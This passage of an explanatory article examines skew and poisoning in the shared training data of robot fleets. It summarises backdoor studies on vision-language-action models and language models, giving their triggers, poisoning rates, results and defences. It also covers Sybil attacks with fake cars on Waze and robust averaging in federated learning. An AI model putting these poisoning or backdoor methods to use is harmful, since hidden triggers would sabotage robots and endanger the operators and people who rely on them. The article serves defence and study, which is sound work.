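| Whole fleet | 100,000 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 93% |

Failures triple at the small site, but the fleet as a whole has 3,000 fewer. The average rises by 3 points because the improvement elsewhere adds 4 and the decline at the small site subtracts only 1. With the other sites at 94.2%, the small site could fall to about 10% before the average dropped below its old level of 90%.

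The average would also be 93% if every site had improved by 3 points, and a larger test would only measure that average more precisely. The supplier has to record where each attempt took place and calculate the results for each site separately.

Tesla's filing shows how the mix of driving conditions affects an average. In North America, cars using the assisted system had 0.12 major collisions per million miles on highways and 0.60 on minor local roads, with an average of 0.20 over all assisted miles. That average would be 0.26 if the rate on each type of road stayed the same but the mix of roads matched manual driving. Comparing the overall assisted and manual averages would therefore overstate the system's advantage. Tesla avoids this by comparing the rates on each type of road separately.

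### Remedies and their costs

Reporting results by site is the easiest remedy, although it only reveals the problem. Most of the effort goes into collecting enough attempts. To reliably detect a fall in success rate from 90% to 70%, a supplier would need about 60 attempts with each model at that site. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% would take nearly 700 with each, which could be weeks of work for a small customer. Checking many sites also produces false alarms. If a supplier investigated every site whose result was two standard deviations below expectations, it would investigate about five of 200 healthy sites.

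Once a supplier knows which site is doing badly, it can make that site's examples count for more in training. Reweighting needs no new data, but it makes the model depend on fewer examples. A common way to estimate this effect is

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of example i, and n_eff is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average about as much random error. With 100,000 examples, raising the small site's share from 5% to 20% reduces n_eff to about 68,000. Raising it to 50% reduces it to 19,000. The other sites may also do slightly worse, and any faulty recordings from the small site will count for more.

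The right weights are not obvious either. Xing and colleagues point to earlier work in which robots did better after researchers gave less weight to fragmented datasets and more to cohesive ones. A supplier that applied this too mechanically could reduce the weight of a site's data just because the site was unusual. Reweighting also cannot supply missing information. Tesla, for example, could not have given more weight to data from its cars in China before it had that data.

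Targeted collection can fill such gaps. In the 2024 study, four people collected enough demonstrations for two new tasks in one afternoon, recording 50 in each of 32 places per task. The tasks were short, such as folding a towel, and the team used a hand-held gripper, so they didn't have to move a robot around. A warehouse might have to stop an arm or pay someone to control it, and sending engineering drivers to eight countries costs far more. The experiments suggest that after about 50 demonstrations of a simple task at one site, it is probably better to move to another. They also suggest that if two sites do different jobs, recording a few of the same jobs at both could stop the model from relying on the surroundings.

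Fine-tuning a separate copy of the model for each site avoids the compromise between sites, and a fault at one site would mostly affect that site's copy. But each copy would learn from much less data and could fit one workstation too closely, as the smallest AgiBot fleets may have done. A supplier with 200 sites and monthly updates would also have to check 2,400 model releases each year, and improvements to the shared model might not work well with every local change.

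A simpler option is for the supplier to keep the old model at the small site in the example. That site would go back to 500 failures and the others would still have 5,500, so the fleet would have 6,000 instead of 7,000. The supplier would have to maintain two models, and the small site would miss later improvements until a new version worked there.

It can also be reasonable to accept some skew. If a failed pick only means another attempt, 4,000 fewer failures elsewhere may be worth 1,000 more at one site, especially if the supplier compensates that customer. Covering every unusual place would be expensive, and if the power law holds, each additional environment brings a smaller gain than the last. Some skew is also useful, such as the extra rare scenes that Tesla's upload rules collect. The employees who defended priority for video makers made a similar argument.

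This argument is much weaker when failures can injure people. Fewer collisions in California don't help a pedestrian in a town with little training data. If collecting local data would cost too much, the company can limit where the machine works or require a person to take over. Tesla's system in China already requires drivers to take over at highway toll stations.

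## Experiments that poison shared robot training data

A company can find skew by calculating results for each site, but this won't reveal a backdoor, because the robot works normally at every site until someone presents the cue. Since 2025, several research teams have planted backdoors in vision-language-action models by adding or altering a small part of the training data. The attack success rates are often high, but the teams assume the attacker has very different powers, some of which would be hard to get in a working fleet.

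*BadVLA* (2025), one of the earliest such attacks, assumed that the robot's owner had outsourced training to a hostile service. An operator that trains its own model is more likely to face an attacker who can contribute recordings but cannot control the training.

### Three bad demonstrations among 323

In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) tested what a dishonest data contributor could do to SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model that runs on consumer hardware. Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025), in *SmolVLA*, first trained the model on 481 datasets that people in homes and laboratories had shared on Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Bühler and Schutera assumed that an attacker could add demonstrations to a shared dataset but could not change how others trained on it. The attack also required someone to put a cue word in the robot's written instruction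 once the robot was in use.

The experiment was much smaller than that collection. The researchers recorded 400 demonstrations of a cheap robot arm picking up a blue Lego brick and placing it on a black square, and they set 80 aside for testing. They trained a model on the other 320, then trained three copies of it further. They used only the clean demonstrations for the first copy, added one poisoned demonstration for the second (a poisoning rate of 0.3%), and added three for the third (0.9%). In the poisoned demonstrations, the instruction contained the cue word and the recorded actions held the arm in one fixed position.

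Each model made 30 attempts without the cue and 90 with it. All three succeeded about half the time without the cue. When the cue was present, the unpoisoned model succeeded in 27.8% of attempts, the model trained with one poisoned demonstration succeeded in 6.7%, and the model trained with three never succeeded.

The 27.8% shows that an unfamiliar word in the instruction confuses even a clean model. The most heavily poisoned model lost 50 percentage points when the cue was added, but it would probably have lost about 22 of those without the poisoning.

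A second measurement helps distinguish a confused model from one with a working backdoor. Bühler and Schutera compared each model's predicted movements with those in the 80 test demonstrations. They scored the match from 0, the worst result in the study, to 1, the best. After one poisoned demonstration, the score was 0.94 with or without the cue, so the arm still moved roughly as it should but usually failed to finish the task. After three, the cue cut the score to 0.17, and only this model had learned to go to the planted position.

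The gap between 27.8% and 6.7% is too large to be explained by chance in the trials. But the researchers trained only one model on each dataset, so some of the gap could come from ordinary differences between training runs. The finding that poisoning did no harm without the cue is also rather imprecise, because with 30 attempts and a success rate near 50%, a loss of ten percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

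Bühler and Schutera did not test any defences. They suggest auditing datasets and looking for unusual movements, which would probably have worked here. Neither the camera image nor the commanded position changed during any poisoned demonstration, so a simple search for recordings without movement would have found all of them.

### Making the robot do a different job

A robot arm that smoothly carries out the wrong task could do more harm than one that freezes, because a frozen arm is easy to notice. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to plant this behavior with an attack called BackdoorVLA. It uses two cues together, a phrase in the instruction and an object in view. Each poisoned demonstration shows the robot carrying out the attacker's whole chosen task, and the attack counts as a success only if the robot completes that task.

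The team poisoned 4% of the demonstrations and tested three models on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of ten tasks. The average attack success rate was 75.4% for OpenVLA, 51.6% for SpatialVLA and 48.2% for π0-fast. For OpenVLA, the rate ranged from 100% in one group to 19% in the most varied group, where the team thinks the poisoned demonstrations covered too few situations.

Li, Zhao and colleagues also attacked π0-fast on a real Franka robot arm. One of the two planted tasks was to put a piece of fried chicken in a rubbish bin. The attack succeeded in 50% of attempts with the cues, and the arm did its normal job in 60% of attempts without them.

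These attackers had some influence over training as well as data. Attack success first rose and then fell as training went on, and the team chose the length of training partly to suit the attack. A fleet operator would choose it for other reasons. The published training objective is also unusual. It adds the average error on the clean demonstrations to the average error on the poisoned ones:

L = L_clean + L_poisoned

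Taken literally, this gives the poisoned 4% as much total weight as the clean 96%, so each poisoned demonstration counts 24 times as much as a clean one. The team may instead have mixed the two sets without reweighting them, in which case every demonstration counted equally.

At 1% poisoning, this kind of attack mostly fails. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted BackdoorVLA to four models, and the robot completed the planted task only 15.5% of the time on average. It nearly always reached for the planted object but often failed to grasp, carry or place it properly. The cue still disrupted the instructed task. With OpenVLA-OFT, one of the four models, the robot failed that task 70% of the time but completed the planted one only 17% of the time.

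Huang and colleagues then raised the average completion rate to 78.2%, still with 1% poisoning (5 of 500 demonstrations in one group of tasks), by giving the attacker a copy of the model and control of its training. The attacker could then adjust the cue object to suit the model and keep the clean data from overwriting what the model learned from the poisoned data. The likely victim would be someone who downloads the finished model, so the 1% cannot be compared directly with the 0.9% in the SmolVLA experiment.

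Further tests on OpenVLA-OFT help show how much control of training mattered. The full method completed the planted task 86.4% of the time in one group of LIBERO tasks. The rate was 68.8% with the adjusted cue but a single shared set of trainable parameters, and 20.4% with the special training but an unadjusted cue. Most of the gain seems to depend on fitting the cue to the model. A contributor with no access to the training could perhaps do this for a public model, but Huang and colleagues did not test such an attacker.

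They tested their full method on a real arm, with 200 clean and 2 poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks. With the cue object present, the arm completed the planted task in 46 of 80 attempts and failed its instructed task in 72 of 80. The same model failed 32 of 80 attempts when the object was absent, so the 72 failures overstate the cue's effect.

### A cue in the arm's starting position

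Changes in lighting or camera angle can make a visible cue unreliable. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using the robot arm's starting position as the cue. The attacker can alter training data but knows nothing about the victim's model and cannot otherwise influence its training. However, the attacker must later set the arm's joints before a task. Guo and colleagues have in mind a maintenance technician, who would have a legitimate reason to do this.

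The team poisoned 10% of the data for five tasks, such as opening a drawer and pressing a button, and trained five different models. With the cue, the real arm failed in 90% to 98% of attempts, depending on the task and model. Without the cue, the success rate was at most four percentage points below that of an unpoisoned model.

The simulated results are weaker, and a few are odd. On the long tasks, one poisoned model succeeded 48.3% of the time without the cue, so it failed 51.7% of the time. With the cue, the reported attack success rate, which is supposed to measure failure, was 45.7%. Unless the team left some failures out of the count, the arm did slightly better with the cue than without it. When an attack aims only to make the robot fail, the failure rate under attack should always be compared with the failure rate without it.

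None of the three defences Guo and colleagues tried was very effective. With the camera images compressed to half quality, the attack still succeeded 86% of the time, which is unsurprising because the cue isn't in the images. A better defence might be for the control software to move the arm to a fixed position before every task, provided the technician could not change that position too.

The same technique has a legitimate use. A dataset's owner could plant a harmless response to a particular starting position, then test whether someone else's model had learned it. In the team's tests, the correct starting position ranked first among the candidates 97.3% of the time. With fleets, a customer might be able to use this to check whether a supplier had trained on its recordings without permission.

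The table compares the four studies. "Failed" means the robot did not complete its instructed task, and "planted task" means it completed the attacker's task.

| Study | What the attacker controls | Poisoning rate | Result with the cue | Success without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera | Added demonstrations; a word in the instruction | 0.9% | Failed: 100% (real arm) | About 50%, the same as the unpoisoned model |
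| Li, Zhao and colleagues | Altered demonstrations and length of training; a phrase and an object | 4% | Planted task: 58.4% (simulation), 50% (real arm) | 74.7% (simulation), 60% (real arm) |
| Guo and colleagues | Altered demonstrations; the arm's starting position | 10% | Failed: 90–98% (real arm), mostly 80–90% (simulation) | 79–97% (real arm) |
| Huang and colleagues | Demonstrations, the model and its training; an object | 1% | Planted task: 78.2% (simulation), 57.5% (real arm) | 87.4% (simulation), 60% (real arm) |

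### Removing a backdoor after training

An operator that suspects a backdoor might train the model further on data it trusts. Huang and colleagues tried this on the model that completed the planted task 86.4% of the time. After 5,000 more training steps on clean data, the rate was still 73.4%. Success at the robot's normal tasks also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so part of the drop in the planted task's success rate may just reflect a less capable robot. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) also note in *TrustVLA* that INFUSE, another group's attack, survives later training on clean data.

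Other defences work while the robot is running. Li, Zhao and colleagues had a language model screen the instructions for cues, which cut BackdoorVLA's success rate on OpenVLA from 75.4% to 54.7%. Adding a protective sentence to every instruction cut the rate to zero, but the robot stopped completing any of its normal tasks.

Defences that look for a suspicious patch in the camera image have done better. The method in *When Attention Betrays* (2026) reconstructs the affected part of the model's visual input. This raised the recovery score on one grasping task from 6.7% to 83.3%, and the average across four tasks was 74.2%. Fu and colleagues look for a small region of the image where masking returns the model's internal activity to normal. Neither approach seems likely to help against a cue in the instruction or the arm's starting position.

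### Does the share or the number of poisoned examples matter?

Three poisoned demonstrations were enough to disable the Lego robot, but they made up nearly 1% of a tiny dataset. Whether three would also be enough in a large fleet depends on how the number needed, n, grows with the number of clean demonstrations, N. One simple way to write this is

n ∝ N^β

If only the poisoned share of the data matters, β is 1 and the attacker has to add poisoned demonstrations in proportion to the fleet's data. If only the number of poisoned demonstrations matters, β is 0 and the fleet's size gives no protection. The community collection behind SmolVLA has about 22,900 demonstrations, 72 times as many as the Lego dataset. An attacker who needed three poisoned demonstrations in the Lego dataset would need about 215 in this collection if β is 1, 25 if β is 0.5, and three if β is 0. Bühler and Schutera round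 the share up to 1% and estimate 230, but they call it an open question whether the attack would work at that scale.

The best evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters comes from language models. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents made models of every size produce gibberish after a cue phrase, while 100 did not. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

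Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

This makes sense if the cue never appears in clean data, because then no amount of added clean text contradicts what the model learns about the cue. Similarly, in the invented warehouse fleet, more examples of flat boxes did little to help with wedged ones.

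The poisoned share of the data may matter more in robot training. Souly and colleagues trained for longer when they had more data, so each model was trained on every poisoned document regardless of how much clean text there was. Robotics teams often train for a fixed number of steps and draw from the same demonstrations repeatedly. Bühler and Schutera used 40,000 steps for the final stage. If each step used 64 examples (an invented figure) and all demonstrations were equally long, the training program would draw from the three poisoned demonstrations about 23,800 times. With 22,900 clean demonstrations and the same number of steps, it would draw from the poisoned ones only about 335 times, which might still be enough for the attack to work.

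There is also some evidence from robots that clean data interferes with a backdoor. Huang and colleagues found that in ordinary training at a 1% poisoning rate, clean and poisoned examples pulled the model's parameters in conflicting directions 68% of the time. Li, Zhao and colleagues suspect that clean data also weakened their attack when they trained for too long.

When Li, Zhao and colleagues varied the poisoning rate, average attack success on OpenVLA was 61% with 2% poisoning, 75% with 4% and 76% with 10%. But a higher rate also meant more poisoned demonstrations, so the result doesn't separate the effect of their share of the data from the effect of their number. None of the four robot studies kept the number of poisoned demonstrations fixed while adding clean ones, so applying the language-model finding to robots is conjecture.

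The number of poisoned demonstrations needed probably also depends on what the attacker wants the robot to do. Three were enough to teach an arm to go to one position, but five out of 500 were usually too few to teach a whole planted task by ordinary means.

Adding clean data could make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 5,000 number lists written by a model that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and each request for a list mentioned the name Michael. The trained model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists from requests without that name, it answered in German on 72% of the test questions that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

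Clarke and colleagues propose that the model can't learn from the poisoned lists alone whether German goes with the name or with the task of continuing a list, because the two always appear together. Training tends to favour the task, but clean examples of the same task show that the name makes the difference. A classifier of handwritten digits behaved similarly, so the effect isn't limited to language models. None of these studies tested the effect on robots, but a fleet's data has the same structure, with a few poisoned recordings among many clean ones of the same job.

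### How a working loop differs from a fixed dataset

In all four robot studies, the poisoned demonstrations went straight into a fixed training set. A fleet's recordings would normally have to pass several steps first, and each could remove some of the poison. If an attacker submits n poisoned recordings, the expected number that reach training with the cue intact is

n′ = n · u · q · r

where u is the fraction that the upload rule selects, q is the fraction of those that pass the quality checks, and r is the fraction of those in which the cue survives relabelling. Suppose an attacker submits 100 recordings, the upload rule takes half, the checks reject 90% of those, and relabelling removes the cue from half of the rest. On average, 2.5 would get through. In practice the checks would tend to accept or reject similar recordings together, so the result is more likely to be either none or about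 25.

SmolVLA's own training data went through steps like these. Shukor and colleagues selected datasets by robot type, number of demonstrations, overall quality and image coverage. Many task descriptions were vague or missing, so they had a vision-language model write new ones. This rewriting might remove a cue word from the instructions, but the vision-language model saw the original text as well as sample images, so it might also copy the word. Bühler and Schutera added their poison after this stage and did not test whether a cue word would survive it.

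Checking outcomes would be a stronger obstacle. A frozen arm would count as a failure, so the Lego attack would have given the policy nothing to copy in the AgiBot experiment with 96 robots. In the reinforcement-learning system of Wang and colleagues, a frozen arm would earn no reward. While the robots work, that system also updates only the part of the policy that produces movements, leaving the part that interprets images and instructions fixed. This might make it harder to teach the policy a new cue, though the team did not design it for that purpose.

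*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) reports that earlier attacks on reinforcement learning had limited success on a real wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner, because the attacker could alter only part of what the robot sensed. A newer attack worked better, and the robot still reached its goal in 89.1% of runs without the cue that triggers the attack.

In other ways, a working loop could be easier to poison than a fixed dataset. An attacker can contribute every month. If 2.5 poisoned recordings get through each month and the replay buffer keeps them, it will hold 30 after a year. Giving extra weight to recent data, as Wang and colleagues do, would also increase a poisoned recording's influence in its first hours.

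Outcome checks can also fail when the person who takes over a robot labels the result, because a dishonest operator can record the wrong task and call it a success. This would be much harder if a second person labeled the attempt without knowing who had controlled the robot.

In a "clean-label" attack, the attacker alters the recorded observations but leaves the actions correct, so a person reviewing the recordings for mistakes would find none. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) found that poisoning a small fraction of the training data this way gave an attacker near-perfect control of policies trained by imitation, which otherwise performed almost normally.

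A loop that checks outcomes carefully would probably stop an outsider from disabling its robots with a few crude recordings. An insider, or a customer with a properly registered robot, seems a more serious threat. So does a poisoned public model that a company uses as its starting point, because the checks on the fleet's own data would not apply to it.

All four robotics teams attacked models they had trained themselves, so their work cannot show whether anyone has poisoned a commercial fleet. A company's ordinary performance figures wouldn't show this either.

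A company could test how vulnerable its own loop is to poisoning. It could plant a fixed number of recordings with a harmless cue and response, put them through its real upload rules, checks and relabelling, and train test models that never leave the laboratory. Repeating the test with the same number of planted recordings but ten and a hundred times as much clean data would show whether the size of its fleet offers any protection.

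## Fake cars in a crowdsourced traffic map

Some researchers planted backdoors in their own robot models, but others fed false data to a live traffic map that was already in public use and changed what it displayed. Phones send their positions and speeds to a server, which combines them and gives every nearby driver the same result within minutes. The map is not a retrained robot model, but as in a fleet, many devices contribute to one output that they all use.

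Waze is a navigation app that had about 50 million users when Google bought it in 2013. It estimates traffic from its users' GPS readings and changes their routes to avoid jams. Users can also report accidents, hazards and road closures. *Exploiting Social Navigation* (2014) described an attack on Waze using fake drivers. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015), Wang, Wang and colleagues made the attack far larger and proposed a defence. In computer security, a "Sybil" is an invented identity.

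### What simulated phones could make Waze show

The team, based mainly at the University of California, Santa Barbara, ran the Waze app in emulators, programs that imitate a phone, and gave them false GPS positions. One emulator could report any kind of event at any of the 50 or more places the team tried. Each event stayed on the map for about 30 minutes unless two users in a row marked it "not there". An attacker could keep it there longer by sending another fake car to thank the first one for the report.

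False jams were almost as easy to create. On a road with no real Waze users, one simulated car could turn the road red on the map by driving slowly. It had to stay below about 40 mph on a highway with a 65 mph limit, or 15 mph on a residential street. The team got the same result on 18 other roads in five US states and British Columbia. Waze automatically rerouted drivers when a detour looked faster than the jammed road.

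On a busier road, fake cars have to compete with real ones. To find out how Waze combined conflicting reports, the team sent groups of slow and fast simulated cars past the same point. The speeds Waze displayed fitted this formula:

S = (S_maj · max(N_s, N_f) + S_avg · min(N_s, N_f)) / (N_s + N_f)

Here N_s and N_f are the numbers of slow and fast cars, S_avg is the average speed of all the cars, and S_maj is the speed of the larger group. The larger group therefore counts for more than in a plain average.

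If 11 fake cars drive along a highway at 20 mph and nine real cars at 65 mph, the plain average is about 40 mph, the threshold for a jam, but the formula gives 29 mph. With nine fake cars and 11 real ones, the formula gives 56 mph and the map shows no jam. A small minority of fake cars has little effect on a rule like this, but the estimate shifts quickly toward their speed once they outnumber the real ones.

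An attacker needs a majority only among the cars on one stretch of road at one time, so the total number of users hardly matters. On an otherwise empty road, one car is a majority. The ten faulty robots in the invented warehouse fleet had the same advantage with wedged boxes.

A false jam disappeared after 25 to 30 minutes if no other cars passed, and within five minutes once the combined speed returned to normal. To keep one going, the team sent three slow simulated cars through every ten minutes, along with two fast ones to represent real drivers. The jam lasted the whole 50-minute test.

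A laptop could run only about ten emulators, so the team worked out how the app communicated with Waze's servers and wrote a small program that sent the same messages. One ordinary server could then run 1,000 fake cars using 2% of its processing power. The team simulated all 1,000 driving along a remote Texas highway at 15 mph. A jam appeared on the map after five minutes and stayed until the test ended an hour later.

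False reports of accidents, construction and objects on the road appeared on Google Maps about two minutes after they appeared on Waze, but the false jams did not. Google Maps displayed the reports without verifying them, so an attacker could mislead its users without sending it any data.

### How the team limited harm

The researchers chose roads with almost no traffic and usually worked between 2 and 5 in the morning. They scanned the area continuously for real Waze users and stopped if any came near, which happened in two of the congestion tests. Their university's ethics board approved the study.

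These precautions also limit the evidence. The "real" drivers that the fake cars outvoted were simulated too, and nobody measured how many people would have followed a false detour. The team also inferred the formula from outside Waze, so the app may have used other information that the tests didn't reveal, such as an account's age.

### How Waze responded

The team tried to reach Waze through several contacts at Google before first writing up its results in November 2014. *Ghost Riders*, the later journal version (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), reports that by October 2015 the app had begun reporting a user's position only during active driving, which cut the location data sent to the server by a factor of nearly ten. The reason given in Waze's documentation was to save energy.

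The story reached the news in April 2016. Waze replied the next day that it had added safeguards to "prevent ghost riders from affecting system behavior", according to Splinter's *Waze comes up with a fix for hack*. One safeguard disguised the messages between the app and the server, but Splinter's *The trick that let hackers keep tracking Waze users* reported that a graduate student on the team decoded them in a day. Waze then began working with the researchers. It introduced checks by text message, which the team got around with temporary phone numbers, and stopped revealing exactly when each user had created an account.

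That last change fixed a separate privacy problem. The team had used the creation times to follow individual drivers. Most of the other published changes also concern tracking. They make fake cars somewhat harder to create, but *Ghost Riders* reports no new test of whether 1,000 of them could still cause a jam. Waze may have added better filters without announcing them. According to SlashGear's *Waze*, the company told users that it was intentionally limiting public discussion of its safeguards.

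### Ninety-nine real phones in a handcart

In February 2020, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert published a video of himself playing a similar trick on Google Maps. *Google Maps Hacks* (Weckert, 2020) used 99 second-hand smartphones in a handcart. Nearly empty streets changed from green to red on the map as the cart rolled along them.

Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020) adds details from an interview. Each phone had its own SIM card and was running navigation. The cart had to keep moving, and if a car drove past at normal speed, the jam disappeared.

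A Google spokesperson responded with good humour, telling ABC News that Google Maps was working to distinguish cars from motorcycles but that "we haven't quite cracked traveling by the wagon" (*Artist tricks Google Maps into recording traffic jam with 99 cellphones*, 2020). Google did not dispute the result, and one of its Maps engineers wrote that he believed it was possible. But the evidence is a video and the artist's account, without the repeated trials of the Waze study.

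The effect of the passing car suggests that Google combined speeds differently from Waze. With 99 phones at walking pace and one car at 30 mph, the Waze formula would still give walking pace. Google may have treated one fast vehicle as good evidence of a clear road. That would make false jams harder to create, but a motorcycle weaving through a real jam could make the road look clear. This may be one reason Google wanted to distinguish motorcycles from cars.

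Weckert's phones were genuine and, as far as anyone knows, reported their true positions and speeds. The error was in assuming that each slow phone meant a slow car. Verifying the phones' identities would not have exposed the trick.

### Phones that vouch for each other

Waze would find it hard to verify its users' phones because an attacker controls the phone, or the program imitating it, and can forge whatever data the server requests. *Ghost Riders* describes a way around each of the usual checks, including email addresses, text messages, phone serial numbers and network addresses.

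Wang and colleagues propose checking which phones have been near each other instead. When two phones appear to be close, the server tells one to broadcast a random Wi-Fi name. The other must report the name, which a program on a distant server can't detect. In tests with cars on a highway at about 65 mph, the exchange worked 98% of the time at distances under 80 metres and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

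Each successful check links the two phones in a graph, and repeated meetings strengthen the link. Invented phones can link freely to each other because the attacker controls both ends, but they can connect to real users only through physical phones that the attacker carries around. The invented phones therefore form a cluster with few connections to the rest of the graph.

An existing algorithm, SybilRank, finds such clusters by spreading trust from a few reliable starting points, such as Wi-Fi access points in known hotels. In each round, the trust that device v receives is

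t′(v) = Σ t(u) · w(u, v) / W(u)

where the sum runs over v's neighbours u, t(u) is the neighbour's current trust, w(u, v) is the strength of the link between them, and W(u) is the total strength of all u's links. After a few rounds, the algorithm divides each device's trust by its number of links and ranks the devices. Little trust gets through to the invented phones, so they should end up near the bottom.

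The team tested this on a simulated graph of 10,000 real users and 1,000 fake ones. The score was the probability that a random fake user would rank below a random real one, so 0.5 was no better than guessing. An attacker with one physical phone could not bring the score below 0.983, even with 50,000 links to real users. Lowering it to 0.5 took at least 500 physical phones, all of which would have to travel around and meet real drivers.

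Smaller groups were harder to find. With 20 fakes and one physical phone, the score was 0.90, so about 1,000 of the 10,000 real users would look more suspicious than a typical fake. Waze could not reasonably ban them all, but it could temporarily give their reports less weight, as the team suggests for new accounts. The defence therefore works best against very large attacks, but an attacker needs only one car on a quiet road. The team cautions that a real city's graph might give different figures.

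Weckert's 99 phones would probably have passed the Wi-Fi check, because they were on the street and could have exchanged names with passing drivers. A check for suspiciously similar routes, one of the methods that *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026) reviews, might have caught them, but a bus full of passengers using their phones would look similar.

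### Which parts apply to robots

A small experiment with robots resembles the Waze attack. Cavorsi, Akgün and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Trust for Resilient Hypothesis Testing with Malicious Robots*, had robotic vehicles drive around a model road network and tell a central server whether their stretch was congested. According to the 2022 conference version, five of the 11 robots were honest, three were malicious, and the malicious ones invented the other three. The fake and malicious robots gave the wrong answer 99% of the time.

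The server compared the radio signals that carried the reports, since messages from one transmitter tend to look alike even when they carry different names. Two methods based on this comparison reduced the server's error rate to 30.5% and 29%, even though liars were in the majority. Those rates are better than guessing but still poor for a traffic map. The check would probably not expose a robot that lied without inventing other robots, because its signal would be distinctive.

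None of these studies retrained a robot model on the false reports. The rest of the comparison with a fleet learning loop is inference.

A company that owns its robots can block fake ones much more easily than Waze can block fake cars. *Trust-Aware Sybil Attack Detection for Resilient Vehicular Communication* (2024) notes that authentication often requires a central authority to issue and check credentials. A fleet owner can be that authority. It can put a secret key in a protected chip in each robot, have the robot sign its recordings, and reject any recording without a valid signature. A program imitating 1,000 robots would then contribute no data unless the attacker had stolen keys.

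Authentication also makes it worthwhile to cap how much data each machine may contribute. Without authentication, an attacker could get around the cap by creating fake machines.

But a valid signature shows only which robot sent a recording and that nobody changed it after signing. If someone shifts the camera or alters the software that runs before the signing step, the robot will still sign the bad recording. A signature also can't expose a staged scene, such as a light-looking box with a heavy weight inside, because the robot's recording of the failed pick would be accurate. Genuine cars driving around an obstacle could similarly have misled Tesla's radar whitelist.

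Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, analysed a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation that times traffic lights using data from cars. False data from one car could cause "massive congestion", according to a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *US smart traffic flow systems vulnerability would allow a single car* (2018). In the simulations, a fifth of the cars took seven minutes to cross a junction that normally took half a minute. Because the attack needs only one car, limiting each car to one identity would not prevent it.

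Chen and colleagues recommend checking the cars' data against sensors that the road operator controls. A warehouse could use a fixed camera or a scale under the conveyor in a similar way. The scale would detect the weight in the staged box, and the fixed camera might show that the robot's own camera had slipped. An attacker would then have to fool both sensors, though someone who worked at the site might manage it.

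An error can also last longer in a retrained model than in a live map. A false jam on Waze disappeared within half an hour unless the attacker kept renewing it, but an error learned from a false recording can remain until someone retrains or replaces the model. However, a robot company can usually hold new recordings for days and check them before training, while a traffic map has to use reports within minutes to be useful.

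## Robust averaging and its cost to unusual sites

In federated learning, the central server never receives the robots' recordings, so it can't check them against footage from a warehouse's fixed cameras. Each robot or site trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends back the change in the model's parameters. The server combines the changes, updates the shared model and sends it out for another round. *ByzFL* (2025), which presents software for testing such systems, gives hospitals and financial institutions as typical users. A robot supplier might choose this arrangement if its customers don't want camera images to leave the building.

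Tesla, Amazon and the two AgiBot projects collect recordings centrally instead. They could still use the same defences by calculating a separate model change for each site before combining the changes.

### How one sender can move the average

The server usually takes a weighted average of the changes. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, write the new model as

w_new = w + Σ (nᵢ/n) · (wᵢ − w)

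Here w stands for the current parameters, wᵢ for site i's parameters after local training, nᵢ for the number of examples at that site, and n for the total. Each site counts in proportion to how much data it has, as it would with pooled data.

The formula does not limit the size of a change. Suppose ten sites count equally, and nine of them send changes to one parameter totaling 4. An attacker at the tenth site who wants the average to be T only has to send 10T − 4. To make it −100, the attacker sends −1,004. A robot with a software fault could do similar damage by accident.

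An attacker can also take over the whole model. Late in training, honest sites' changes are close to zero, so a site with a tenth of the weight can multiply its own change by ten and make the shared model almost exactly the attacker's. If the server doesn't check the example count nᵢ that each site reports, an attacker could probably get most of the weight by overstating it.

### The median and the trimmed mean

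Robust averaging limits this pull. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two common rules, which treat each parameter separately. The median takes the middle value. The trimmed mean drops the c largest and c smallest values and averages the rest. If no more than c senders are bad, every value left after trimming lies between the lowest and highest honest values, so a change of −1,004 does no more harm than a moderately low one.

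An honest site can also send an extreme value. Suppose the parameter controls how firmly a gripper closes. (Parameters in real networks rarely have such a clear meaning, but the arithmetic is the same.) Eight sites handle ordinary boxes and send +1. One honest site handles fragile goods and sends −4, and an attacker also sends −4.

The average of the nine honest sites is 4/9, or 0.44. The plain average of all ten is 0, so the attack causes an error of 0.44. To protect against two bad senders, the server can drop the two highest and two lowest values. This removes both the attacker's −4 and the unusual site's −4, leaving six +1s, which average 1. The error is now 0.56, larger than the error from the attack, because the filter also removed the unusual site.

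The table shows what happens if the attacker sends something else. The right answer is always 0.44.

| Rule | Attacker sends −4 | Attacker sends −400 | Attacker sends +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0 | −39.6 | 0.5 |
| Drop one value at each end | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Drop two values at each end | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Limit each value to between −2 and +2, then average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

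The filters are clearly worth having against an attacker who sends −400. Dropping one value at each end also works well when the attacker sends −4, but only because the attacker and the unusual site happen to agree, so one remains when the other is dropped. When the attacker sends +1 like the ordinary sites, the same rule drops the unusual site, even though it is honest.

The last row is a simple form of clipping, which shortens large changes and leaves small ones unchanged. The fragile-goods site keeps half its influence, and no sender can move the result by more than 0.2 compared with sending 0. But someone has to choose the limit, and these results look so good partly because a limit of 2 suits this example.

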